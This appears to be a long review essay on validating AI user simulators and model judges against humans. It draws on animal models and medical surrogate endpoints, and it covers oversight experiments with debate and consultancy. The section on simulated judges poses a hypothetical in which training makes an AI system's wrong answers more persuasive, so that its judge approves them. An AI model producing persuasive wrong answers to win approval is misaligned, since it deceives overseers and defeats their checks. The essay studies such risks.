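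The two figures are compatible because approval requires much more than one encouraging study. A treatment may help in a small early trial, then fail in a larger one, prove unsafe or lose its funding. Some of the 367 treatments were also too recent to have finished the process, which took a median of ten years. Critics are therefore unfair to animal studies when they quote the 5 per cent figure as a measure of how often those studies are right.

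The 86 per cent figure is weak evidence on whether animal tests can rule out bad drugs, because researchers rarely give patients a treatment that failed in animals. If 100 treatments go forward and 86 have a positive result in people, a stand-in that gave a positive result for every treatment would also have been right 86 times. The reviews were mostly of low quality, and some fields, including stroke, did far worse than the average. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that animal results are worthless, and anyone who cites the swim test as evidence against using simulated people should cite this figure as well.

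### Simulated customers who sound reasonable

Some developers judge user simulators by how their behaviour looks, much as Porsolt's team judged a floating rat. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. When the instructions are incomplete, the agent can question a simulated user, which answers from a fixed set of facts. To validate the simulator, annotators judged whether its replies were reasonable in 20 intermediate situations prepared for each of 20 tasks. Three of the four model configurations passed every time, and the fourth passed 95.8 per cent of the time.

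This check can catch a simulator that invents facts or answers the wrong question, which may be enough for such a narrow role. But it tests only face validity, so a simulator can pass with replies that are each reasonable but, taken together, unlike those of real users, who sometimes forget their order numbers and misread questions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured that difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. People and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most helpful one. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users than with people, probably because those models were bad at following the task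 instructions.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15 per cent of people's, and only 1 per cent were three words or shorter, compared with 29 per cent. One participant who was asked for a name and postcode typed just those, then had to correct a failed login and later could not identify the order. On the same task, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns, compared with the participant's eight.

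One might expect the most lifelike simulator to give the most accurate success rate. To check, Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success with simulated and real users:

gap = Σ w_b × |s_sim(b) − s_human(b)|

where s(b) is the success rate in difficulty group b and w_b is that group's share of the tasks. Different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points on this measure. GPT-5.1 behaved quite like a person, averaging 72 out of 100 on the study's four scores for style, sharing of information, clarification and reaction to errors, but its gap was 17.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 53 on the same scores, and its gap was 8.6 points, about as small as the gap between groups of people.

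Gemini 2.5 Flash may have matched people's success rate with this agent because its different faults happened to cancel out, and a new agent could upset that balance, so the match doesn't establish that it is a valid stand-in for customers. The comparison does show that resembling people in conversation and predicting outcomes accurately don't always go together. An attempt to make GPT-5-mini more realistic on 50 of the tasks showed the same thing. When told to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite and volunteered less at the start, as intended. But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

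Simulators also rated the service higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded people's by 55 per cent of the scale's length for the agent's human-likeness and by 18 per cent for its overall performance. The benchmark's automatic scoring disagreed with people in both directions. People judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that 33 per cent of those it marked as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

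The human data in this comparison also have weaknesses. The participants were online workers playing assigned parts, so they were stand-ins for customers who really want a refund. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants seemed careless. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If GPT-5 tended to remove the messiest conversations, the true difference between people and simulators is larger than reported.

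### Which users the simulations misrepresent

An average can be accurate for one group of users and badly wrong for another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. This gave them 18 tasks on which the agent's simulated success rate was 50 per cent. Most groups had about 40 participants, and within the American sample the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

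| Users | Agent's success rate (%) | Average gap from simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but it overstated the agent's performance by more than 10 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For the oldest of them, the gap was nearly 17 points, though that group had only 22 people. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.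 A company that relied on the simulation would have had no sign that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

Averages also concealed errors on particular tasks. According to Seshadri and colleagues, simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants. Where its success rate in simulation was 60 per cent, its rate with those participants was only 39.0 per cent.

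Part of that pattern is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again. An agent with a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at a task has a 44 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as one with no successes. Repeating the simulation might have narrowed the gap without any human participants. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between dialects, however, because both groups did the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results.

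The causes of failure differed between simulated customers and people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each and judged who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the failures and the customer alone in 40.0 per cent. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5 per cent and the customer alone in 62.2 per cent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out orders and neglect how it handles people who misunderstand or leave things out.

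Attempts to fix the simulation made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city brought the simulation 7.9 points closer to Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city moved it 8.6 points further from Kenyans.

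Neither study can show whether simulators rank agents in the wrong order, because people interacted with only one agent in each. The ranking would stay the same if every agent gained 10 points from an easy customer, but it could change if some gained more than others. An agent that is bad at drawing out missing information loses little when the customer volunteers everything, so simulation could rank it above a better interviewer. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 18 assistants for mathematics tutoring and writing, in which adding user profiles brought simulated ratings closer to human ones, but those assistants did not have to operate a company's systems.

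Developers can misrank agents by testing them with different simulators. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, so two companies with equally good agents could publish scores nearly nine points apart.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

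The SOD1 mouse's symptoms are evidence that it shares biology with human patients, because nobody trained it to show them and nothing else would readily explain them. Language models are trained on human writing, and some, such as Centaur, are trained further on human choices. This training is a good reason to expect models to predict people better than mice do on many questions, but it also makes their likeness to people weaker evidence of a shared underlying process. A model trained on many complaints can write an angry message whether or not the process that produces it resembles a person's.

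Checking a simulated person against real people also burdens participants far less than checking a mouse model does. The minocycline trial needed 412 patients, some of whom spent months taking a drug that made them worse. Zhou's team needed a similar number of people, but each only had to hold conversations with a customer service agent, and Seshadri's participants finished four tasks expected to take 35 to 40 minutes in total. Medical researchers often use animals because they cannot ethically begin with people, but a company testing a shopping assistant usually can.

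Checks on simulated humans do expire sooner than checks on animal models. Laboratories can use one strain of mouse for decades, whereas developers replace AI models within months, and even a changed prompt can alter the results. After Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, although some of those changes were probably due to chance. A developer who validated last year's simulator has to test the new one again, but this is usually feasible.

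The comparison with animal models fits best where human judgment is expensive or unavailable. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so even a modest human sample is expensive, and few people are qualified to judge a long technical argument. Researchers studying how people will supervise AI systems more capable than today's cannot yet show people those systems' work, so they have to extrapolate from the cases they could check, as a laboratory does with a new kind of antidepressant.

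## Whether a proxy that tracks an outcome also tracks the effect of a change

Developers usually consult a simulated judge to find out whether retraining a system or rewriting its instructions has improved its answers. The judge may get this wrong even if it agrees with people about individual answers. Medicine had a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of an outcome such as survival. Doctors expected drugs that improved a measurement to lengthen lives, because patients with better measurements lived longer. Several of these drugs did not lengthen lives, and statisticians worked out why.

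### Better measurements and more deaths

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that doctors prescribed them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared these drugs with a placebo. The trial's design favored the drugs, because it included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

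NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder problems gave no warning of the extra deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by avoiding flecainide in heart conditions that CAST had not studied.

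Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and people with high HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. In a trial of 15,067 high-risk patients who all took a statin, those who also took torcetrapib had 72 per cent more HDL and 25 per cent less LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, after a year. The trial ended early, in December 2006. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that torcetrapib increased the share of patients with cardiovascular events by 1.2 percentage points and the share who died by 0.4 points. In relative terms, the risk of death was 58 per cent higher.

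Researchers disagree about why cardiovascular events increased. *Beyond Body Weight* blames side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including higher blood pressure. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that these side effects would have had to be implausibly strong, because the change in LDL should have cut deaths by 25 per cent and the change in HDL by 75 per cent. If both benefits had been real, the risk would have fallen to about a fifth of its original level (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19). Side effects would then have had to multiply it almost sevenfold to produce the observed 25 per cent increase in cardiovascular events.

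A trial of a related drug, evacetrapib, supports that argument. The drug also improved patients' cholesterol, but in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found that 12.9 per cent of those taking it had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8 per cent on placebo. Side effects may well explain torcetrapib's extra deaths, but they don't explain why better cholesterol brought no benefit in either trial.

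In 1996 Fleming and DeMets described four ways a surrogate that correlates with the true outcome can still mislead. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI oversight.

| Fault | In medicine | With a simulated judge |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate accompanies the outcome but doesn't cause it | A drug raises HDL, which may only be a sign of good health | Training improves the formatting, which the judge likes because careful writers use it |
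| The treatment changes only one of several causes of the outcome | A drug lowers cholesterol but leaves other causes of heart attacks alone | Training removes the false citations that the judge checks but leaves bad reasoning |
| The treatment works in a way the surrogate misses | A cancer drug prolongs life without shrinking tumours much at first | The system gets better at long tasks, but the judge reads only the opening steps |
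| The treatment has other effects, unrelated to the disease | Torcetrapib raises blood pressure | Training makes wrong answers more persuasive |

A surrogate that misses a benefit can lead a developer to discard a good change, and the other faults can lead to the release of a useless or harmful one.

### The surrogacy condition

The statistician Ross Prentice stated the surrogacy condition formally in 1989. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, it is

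P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In other words, knowing the treatment adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome based on the surrogate. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y). A correlation between surrogate and outcome establishes only this second, weaker requirement.

Whether a fall in cholesterol means a lower risk of heart disease depends on the drug that caused it. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) points out that statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, whereas hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowered cholesterol but caused more cardiac events.

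The paper's main result is that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome and still fail to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. Suppose that, within each group of a trial, plotting patients' true outcomes against their surrogate values gives a straight line. If the treatment makes that line steeper, the average surrogate value can fall while the average outcome rises.

The paper describes something similar for bowel growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people on placebo develop adenomas, and 10 of them have dangerous ones. A drug prevents many of the harmless adenomas but makes others worse, so among every 100 people taking it, the number with adenomas falls to 30 but the number with dangerous ones rises to 15.

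*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment is associated with a higher surrogate, and a higher surrogate is associated with a higher outcome, but the treatment lowers the outcome.

### A judge that approves more wrong answers

The same thing can happen to a simulated judge. Suppose an AI system answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the judge approves 80 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Further training reduces accuracy to 55 per cent but makes the wrong answers much more persuasive, so the judge now approves 70 per cent of them.

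| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 55% |
| Correct answers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved | 30% | 70% |
| All answers approved | 60% | 75.5% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 80% | 58% |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 30% | 45% |
| Correlation between approval and correctness | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Approval rises from 60 per cent (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30) to 75.5 per cent (0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.70) even though the system is less accurate after training. Approval still correlates with correctness, but much more weakly. The surrogacy condition fails because an approved answer from the old system has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, while one from the new system has only a 58 per cent chance.

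Knowing the judge's error rates on the old system would make matters worse. A developer who assumed that 80 per cent of approved answers and 30 per cent of rejected ones were still correct would estimate the new system's accuracy at about 68 per cent. The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose assumes instead that the judge still approves 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, and would give an estimate of 91 per cent ((0.755 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30)).

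Checking a random sample of 200 of the new system's answers against ground truth would expose the problem quickly. The judge would approve about 151 of them. The developer would expect about 121 of those to be correct but would find about 88, a gap far too large to be chance. Counting the correct answers in the whole sample would reveal less, because a fall from 120 to 110 between samples of 200 could easily be chance. Testing the surrogacy condition can therefore require fewer checks than measuring the decline. But the checkers have to recognise the wrong answers that fooled the judge, which may be persuasive enough to fool people too.

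### Correlation across patients and across trials

A surrogate can correlate with an outcome across patients or across trials, and the two are easy to confuse. Across patients, people whose tumours shrink live longer than people whose tumours don't. A correlation across trials would mean that the drugs that shrink tumours most also lengthen lives most. Only the correlation across trials concerns the effects of treatment, because patients whose tumours shrink may have been healthier to begin with and might have lived longer on any drug.

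DeMets and colleagues illustrate the difference with 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For a drug's effect on the time before the cancer worsened, another common surrogate, the correlation with its effect on survival was 0.42. Both measures probably miss benefits that appear later.

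For a simulated judge, agreement with people on individual answers is like the correlation across patients. A developer needs the equivalent of a correlation across trials, which would show whether, over many changes to an AI system, the changes that raise the judge's ratings also raise people's ratings. Some of the best evidence for simulated judgment is of this kind, including AlpacaFarm's rankings of models and Hewitt and colleagues' correlation between predicted and measured treatment effects.

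A single match between a simulated and a human effect is weak evidence. Margueritte and colleagues show that a researcher can rescale any measurement that the treatment changes until its average effect equals the true one. For example, if a new prompt raises users' satisfaction by 4 points and lengthens answers by 20 words, counting 0.2 points per word reproduces the effect exactly, even if the extra length had nothing to do with the rise in satisfaction.

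Medical researchers seldom have enough trials to estimate a correlation across them precisely. AI developers can compare dozens of systems in the time it takes to recruit patients for one drug trial, but the evidence covers only the kind of change they tested. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate for drugs that treat high blood pressure, but DeMets and colleagues warn that such validation may not extend to another class of drug, or even to another drug in the same class. What oncologists learned about tumour shrinkage from chemotherapy trials doesn't automatically apply to checkpoint inhibitors, which work differently. Similarly, a judge that has correctly ranked dozens of prompt changes may not be able to rank systems trained to argue.

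### Simulated participants as surrogate endpoints

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) apply this theory to simulated people in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They work at Spotify, a music company that, like most internet companies, relies on A/B tests, which randomly show users one of two versions of a product. They ask when a company could run such a test on a language model and still learn the effect on its users.

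If simulated answers had the same distribution as human ones, any ordinary analysis would work, but Persson and colleagues consider that unrealistic. They propose calibrating the simulated answers instead. Let X be what the company knows about a user, S the simulated answer and Y the real one. From earlier experiments that recorded all three, the company learns the average human answer that goes with each simulated one:

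μ(x, s) = average of Y when X = x and S = s

It then runs the new experiment on simulated users only, converts each answer with μ, and takes the difference between the two versions:

effect = average of μ(X, S) under version 1 − average of μ(X, S) under version 0

The simulated users can be very wrong about the level of an answer, as long as the error is regular enough for μ to correct it.

Calibration gives the right effect under two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to users with the same X, with the simulated answer as the surrogate. Comparability requires the relationship between simulated and human answers to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that an update to the language model could break comparability. A calibration may therefore stop being valid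 within six months.

Randomness in the model's answers causes a further problem, because a noisy surrogate makes the calibrated effect too small. In the simplest case, the estimate shrinks by the factor

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the model's typical answer from case to case (beyond what X explains), σ² is the variance of its answers to the same case, and K is the number of answers the company averages. If V and σ² are equal, one answer per case halves the estimated effect. Averaging ten answers recovers 91 per cent of it. This removes only random noise, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time stays wrong.

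Persson and colleagues also propose a test that can show that surrogacy is false. The company fits μ on some of its past experiments, applies it to others, and checks whether the average human answer equals the average calibrated answer for *each* version separately. In the example of the persuasive system, a calibration fitted to equal numbers of answers from both systems would estimate the old system's accuracy at 55 per cent and the new one's at 60 per cent, when the true figures are 60 and 55. The test would reveal these five-point errors in opposite directions. If the company pooled the two systems before checking, the errors would cancel and the calibration would pass.

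### What calibration recovered from old headlines

Persson and colleagues tried this on real data from A/B tests by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that was not. Question headlines reduced clicks by 11.6 per 10,000 views. They then asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions. The model could not complete the headlines from their first four words, so they found little sign that it had memorised them.

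The model's raw predictions gave a reduction of 4.5 clicks per 10,000 views, or 39 per cent of the human effect. A linear calibration raised this to 5.6 clicks, and two more flexible methods raised it to 7.2 and 7.9. The last two estimates were still only 62 and 68 per cent of the human effect, though the paper describes the flexible methods as closing the gap because the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Some of the improvement may have come from headline length rather than the language model, because the calibration used both, and length can differ between a question and its alternative.

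The falsification test rejected the linear calibration but not the flexible ones. This is weak support for the flexible ones because Persson and colleagues pooled both kinds of headline. They acknowledge that the result therefore concerns the overall click rate, not the difference between headlines. One calibration passed even though its average error was 7.9 clicks per 10,000 views, about two-thirds of the effect it was supposed to measure.

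They also derived a limit on how wrong a calibrated effect could be if the new cases looked unlike the old ones. On the Upworthy data, this limit was 3.3, which is too loose to be useful because a difference between click rates can never exceed 1. The calibration itself held up well there, with an actual error from this source of about 0.0001.

Spotify calls the Upworthy data a "near-ideal" case. The outcome is a click, the treatments are short pieces of text, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what makes a headline work. The effect of a new layout or pricing scheme would be harder to predict. Persson and colleagues also doubt that a company can solve the problem by training a model on its ordinary user records. Such a model would imitate users better, but its training data would not show how they respond to deliberate changes. Training it on past experiments,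 with labels for which version each user saw, gives it a better chance of predicting the effect of the next change if that change resembles the earlier ones.

Their main conclusion is that a test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption", whereas a randomised test on people is correct by design. Past experiments can show that the assumptions are false, but not that they hold for an untried treatment. Testing on simulated users is therefore hardest to justify for new treatments, where it would also save the most.

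Simulated answers are at a disadvantage here even compared with the surrogates that failed in medicine. The electrocardiograms behind CAST recorded something that had happened in a treated patient, so they could show an unexpected effect. A language model's prediction can't, because, as Ji and colleagues observe, it contains no information beyond what the researcher gave the model and what the model learned in training.

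Some treatments are less novel than others, though, and a company that has tested 3,000 headlines can reasonably trust a calibrated prediction about the next one. Spotify suggests using simulated users to discard weak ideas before running experiments on people. If a company can also test the new treatment on a few real users, it can use their results to correct the simulated result, as in prediction-powered inference, and no longer has to rely on the assumptions behind the calibrated prediction.

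### When the treatment changes the person

In a clinical trial, a patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can see how the same patient would have done on the other. A researcher can try to avoid this problem by giving the same simulated person both treatments and comparing the answers, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two answers may come from different simulated people.

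Lin and colleagues give the example of testing two health coaching agents on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. The man's description doesn't say how fit he is, so the language model infers this from the conversation. In its training data, people who discuss exercise technically are often athletes, so it tends to portray the man as an athlete when he talks to the technical coach. Lin and colleagues call this "user drift". A real man's fitness when he joined the study could not depend on which coach he later met.

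The average simulated answer under treatment a is

Σ P(u | a, description) × (average answer of a user of type u under a)

where the sum runs over all the types of user who fit the description. In a randomised trial the first term would be P(u | description), the same for both treatments. Suppose athletes rate either coach 60 out of 100 and everyone else rates either coach 80, so the coaches are equally good. If the technical coach turns 80 per cent of simulated users into athletes and the other coach turns 20 per cent into athletes, their average ratings will be 64 and 76. The company would see a 12-point difference between two identical coaches. More simulated users would only make it more confident in the mistake.

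Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking simulated users about things the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. In one experiment, simulated Americans with a specified age and sex read a statement that favoured one answer to a political question. In two others, simulated users discussed a book or a film with an assistant that the researchers had told to praise or criticise it. The researchers asked each control question in a separate copy of the conversation so the answers could not influence one another.

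The control answers differed between treatments for most of the models. In the film experiment, they drifted very little for the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B. Lin and colleagues suggest that drift comes from a model's ability to infer what kind of person would be in a given conversation. If so, drift could be worse in better models.

Their remedy is to describe the simulated users in more detail. They ask the simulated users in both conditions about, say, their religion, choose one of the answers at random, add it to the description used in both conditions, and rerun the experiment. In the political experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the drift in several models. Adding religion and then answers to questions closely related to the experiment reduced it. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few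 rounds and then settled. In the conversations about books and films, the remedy worked for many models but not all.

The evidence for drift is good, but its size is less certain. Some of the controls were other political opinions, which a leading statement might change in real people too. Random variation also makes the two sets of answers differ a little even without drift. More importantly, Lin and colleagues did not compare the corrected effects with human ones. They showed that the remedy makes the two simulated groups more alike, but it may still give the wrong answer.

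Oversight experiments with persona judges could have the same problem. If a judge described only as a 45-year-old nurse reads a technical debate in one condition and a plain-language consultancy in the other, the model may simulate two nurses with different knowledge of science. Some of the apparent benefit of debate would then come from that difference in knowledge.

### Testing simulations on well-supported human effects

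Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested how often simulated people reproduce well-supported effects from psychology and economics. They rebuilt 12 published studies and scored 45 hypotheses from them, each supported by later independent research on people. Ten language models played the participants under four conditions: no instruction, a request to act as a human participant, a demographic description, and a description with a life story. Each combination of model and condition produced 6,588 simulated participants.

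Where the human study had found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed either no effect or the opposite effect. For example, people choose differently depending on whether the same options are presented as gains or losses, but the models often chose the safe option both times. Earlier digital twins had reproduced this kind of framing effect, so success with one model and set of instructions may not carry over to another.

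Liu and colleagues also calculated the probability that the human and simulated evidence pointed to the same conclusion:

agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h₊, h₋ and h₀ are the probabilities, given the human data, that the effect is positive, negative or absent, and the a's are the same probabilities given the simulated data. If a positive effect is 95 per cent likely and no effect 5 per cent likely given the human data, but 10 and 90 per cent likely respectively given the simulated data, agreement is 0.14. A simulation that left all three possibilities equally likely would score 0.33. The overall scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59.

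These results look much worse than Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85, partly because the tasks went beyond survey experiments. Liu and colleagues included bargaining and other strategic games. Without a persona, seven of the ten models agreed with people least on those games. Park and colleagues' twins also did badly on economic games. Many of the models Liu and colleagues used were small or cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

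Even when the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. Human studies also vary a great deal. For three of the hypotheses, the paper lists the original effect alongside three later human results. The original framing effect was 1.05, and the later ones were 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97. Across the three hypotheses, five of the nine later results are less than half the original size, and none is more than twice it. The comparison is rough, since the later studies didn't always measure the same thing in the same way. It still suggests that inflated original results explain part of the mismatch, but they can't explain why the simulated effects were more often too large than too small.

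More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Asking a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15. Demographic descriptions raised the average score by 0.034. Adding life stories left the average about the same, but improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11. A developer who adds a life story because it fixed one simulated effect may therefore have made another less accurate.

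## Whether findings with model judges hold for human judges

Experiments on AI oversight usually test whether some form of help makes a judge more accurate. If researchers use models in place of human judges, the help has to affect models and people in much the same way. Otherwise, researchers will draw the wrong conclusions about how people should supervise AI. They can check this fairly directly for debate, because several teams have tried it with both human and model judges.

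### Why researchers use weaker models as judges

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

In consultancy, where the judge questions a single AI, experimenters usually make that AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 per cent. This imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which human raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Many experiments also include direct answering, where the judge gets no help.

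In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on nine sets of questions. Like some earlier researchers, they used weaker models instead of human judges to cut costs and run experiments faster. Human judges in a later experiment took about 11 minutes per debate, and at that pace 75,000 verdicts would take nearly 14,000 hours.

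Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over direct answering was less consistent. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped all but the weakest judge model. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it helped a little or not at all. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

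Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are poor judges partly because their training mostly rewards answering questions directly. People have no such training, and this difference alone could make human and model judges respond differently to debate. The paper lists the lack of human judges as a limitation.

### Where people and models responded alike

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used both human and model judges on a reading task where the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Debate improved the accuracy of both, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kenton and colleagues mention that letting the judge question the debaters in these experiments helped neither humans nor models.

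*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges with strong prior opinions. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies.

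The researchers then gave the same task to model judges. Debate beat consultancy for all of them, as it had for people. Their results were a less reliable guide to the size of the difference. Debate's advantage was 10 points for people but 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

GPT-4o judges with personas copied from the participants were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate. The debaters knew the judge's persona, an advantage they did not have with the human judges. When the debaters did not know the persona, these judges scored 77.3 per cent, still well above the people they imitated. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8 per cent, almost exactly the same as the human judges.

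On individual cases, however, the persona judges agreed with the human judge slightly less often after debates (66.1 per cent of the time) than GPT-4o without a persona did (67.9 per cent). Two judges who are usually right will often agree by chance. If one is right 70 per cent of the time, the other 77 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 61 per cent of true-or-false questions (0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.23). The persona judges' agreement with the human judge was only 5 percentage points above that chance rate. For GPT-4o without a persona, the chance rate is 58 per cent, and its agreement was 10 points higher.

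After debates, the personas made GPT-4o more accurate but less like the participants once that accuracy was accounted for. But in consultancies, they raised its agreement with the participants from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from people's own inconsistency.

These results support using model judges to find out which of two procedures works better for claims of this kind, but not to predict how much a procedure will help people or which claims people will get wrong. GPT-4o was both debater and judge in most of the model experiments, so those experiments did not involve a weaker judge supervising a stronger system, the situation oversight researchers care about.

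### Where debate helped people but not most models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the largest of these comparisons, with 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 from models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged one debate.

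Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). In one condition, the model judges answered without an assigned belief. In the other, their instructions gave them a general belief that was either correct or false. The table gives the model judges' accuracy before and after debate, in per cent, with an asterisk for each statistically significant change.

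| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

Smaller open models did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than tossing a coin. But the paper's title is more definite than these results, because three of the five larger models improved significantly in one condition or the other.

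Without an assigned belief, the models had little room to improve, probably because their training data covered most of the facts. GPT-5.2 gained under 6 points and the human judges gained 16, but GPT-5.2's gain removed a larger share of its errors (37 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the humans).

The human gain is also less certain than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would mean that 15 more people were right after the debate than before. That group started unusually low compared with the other four conditions, which started at 50 to 52 per cent, so some of its improvement may have been regression to the mean.

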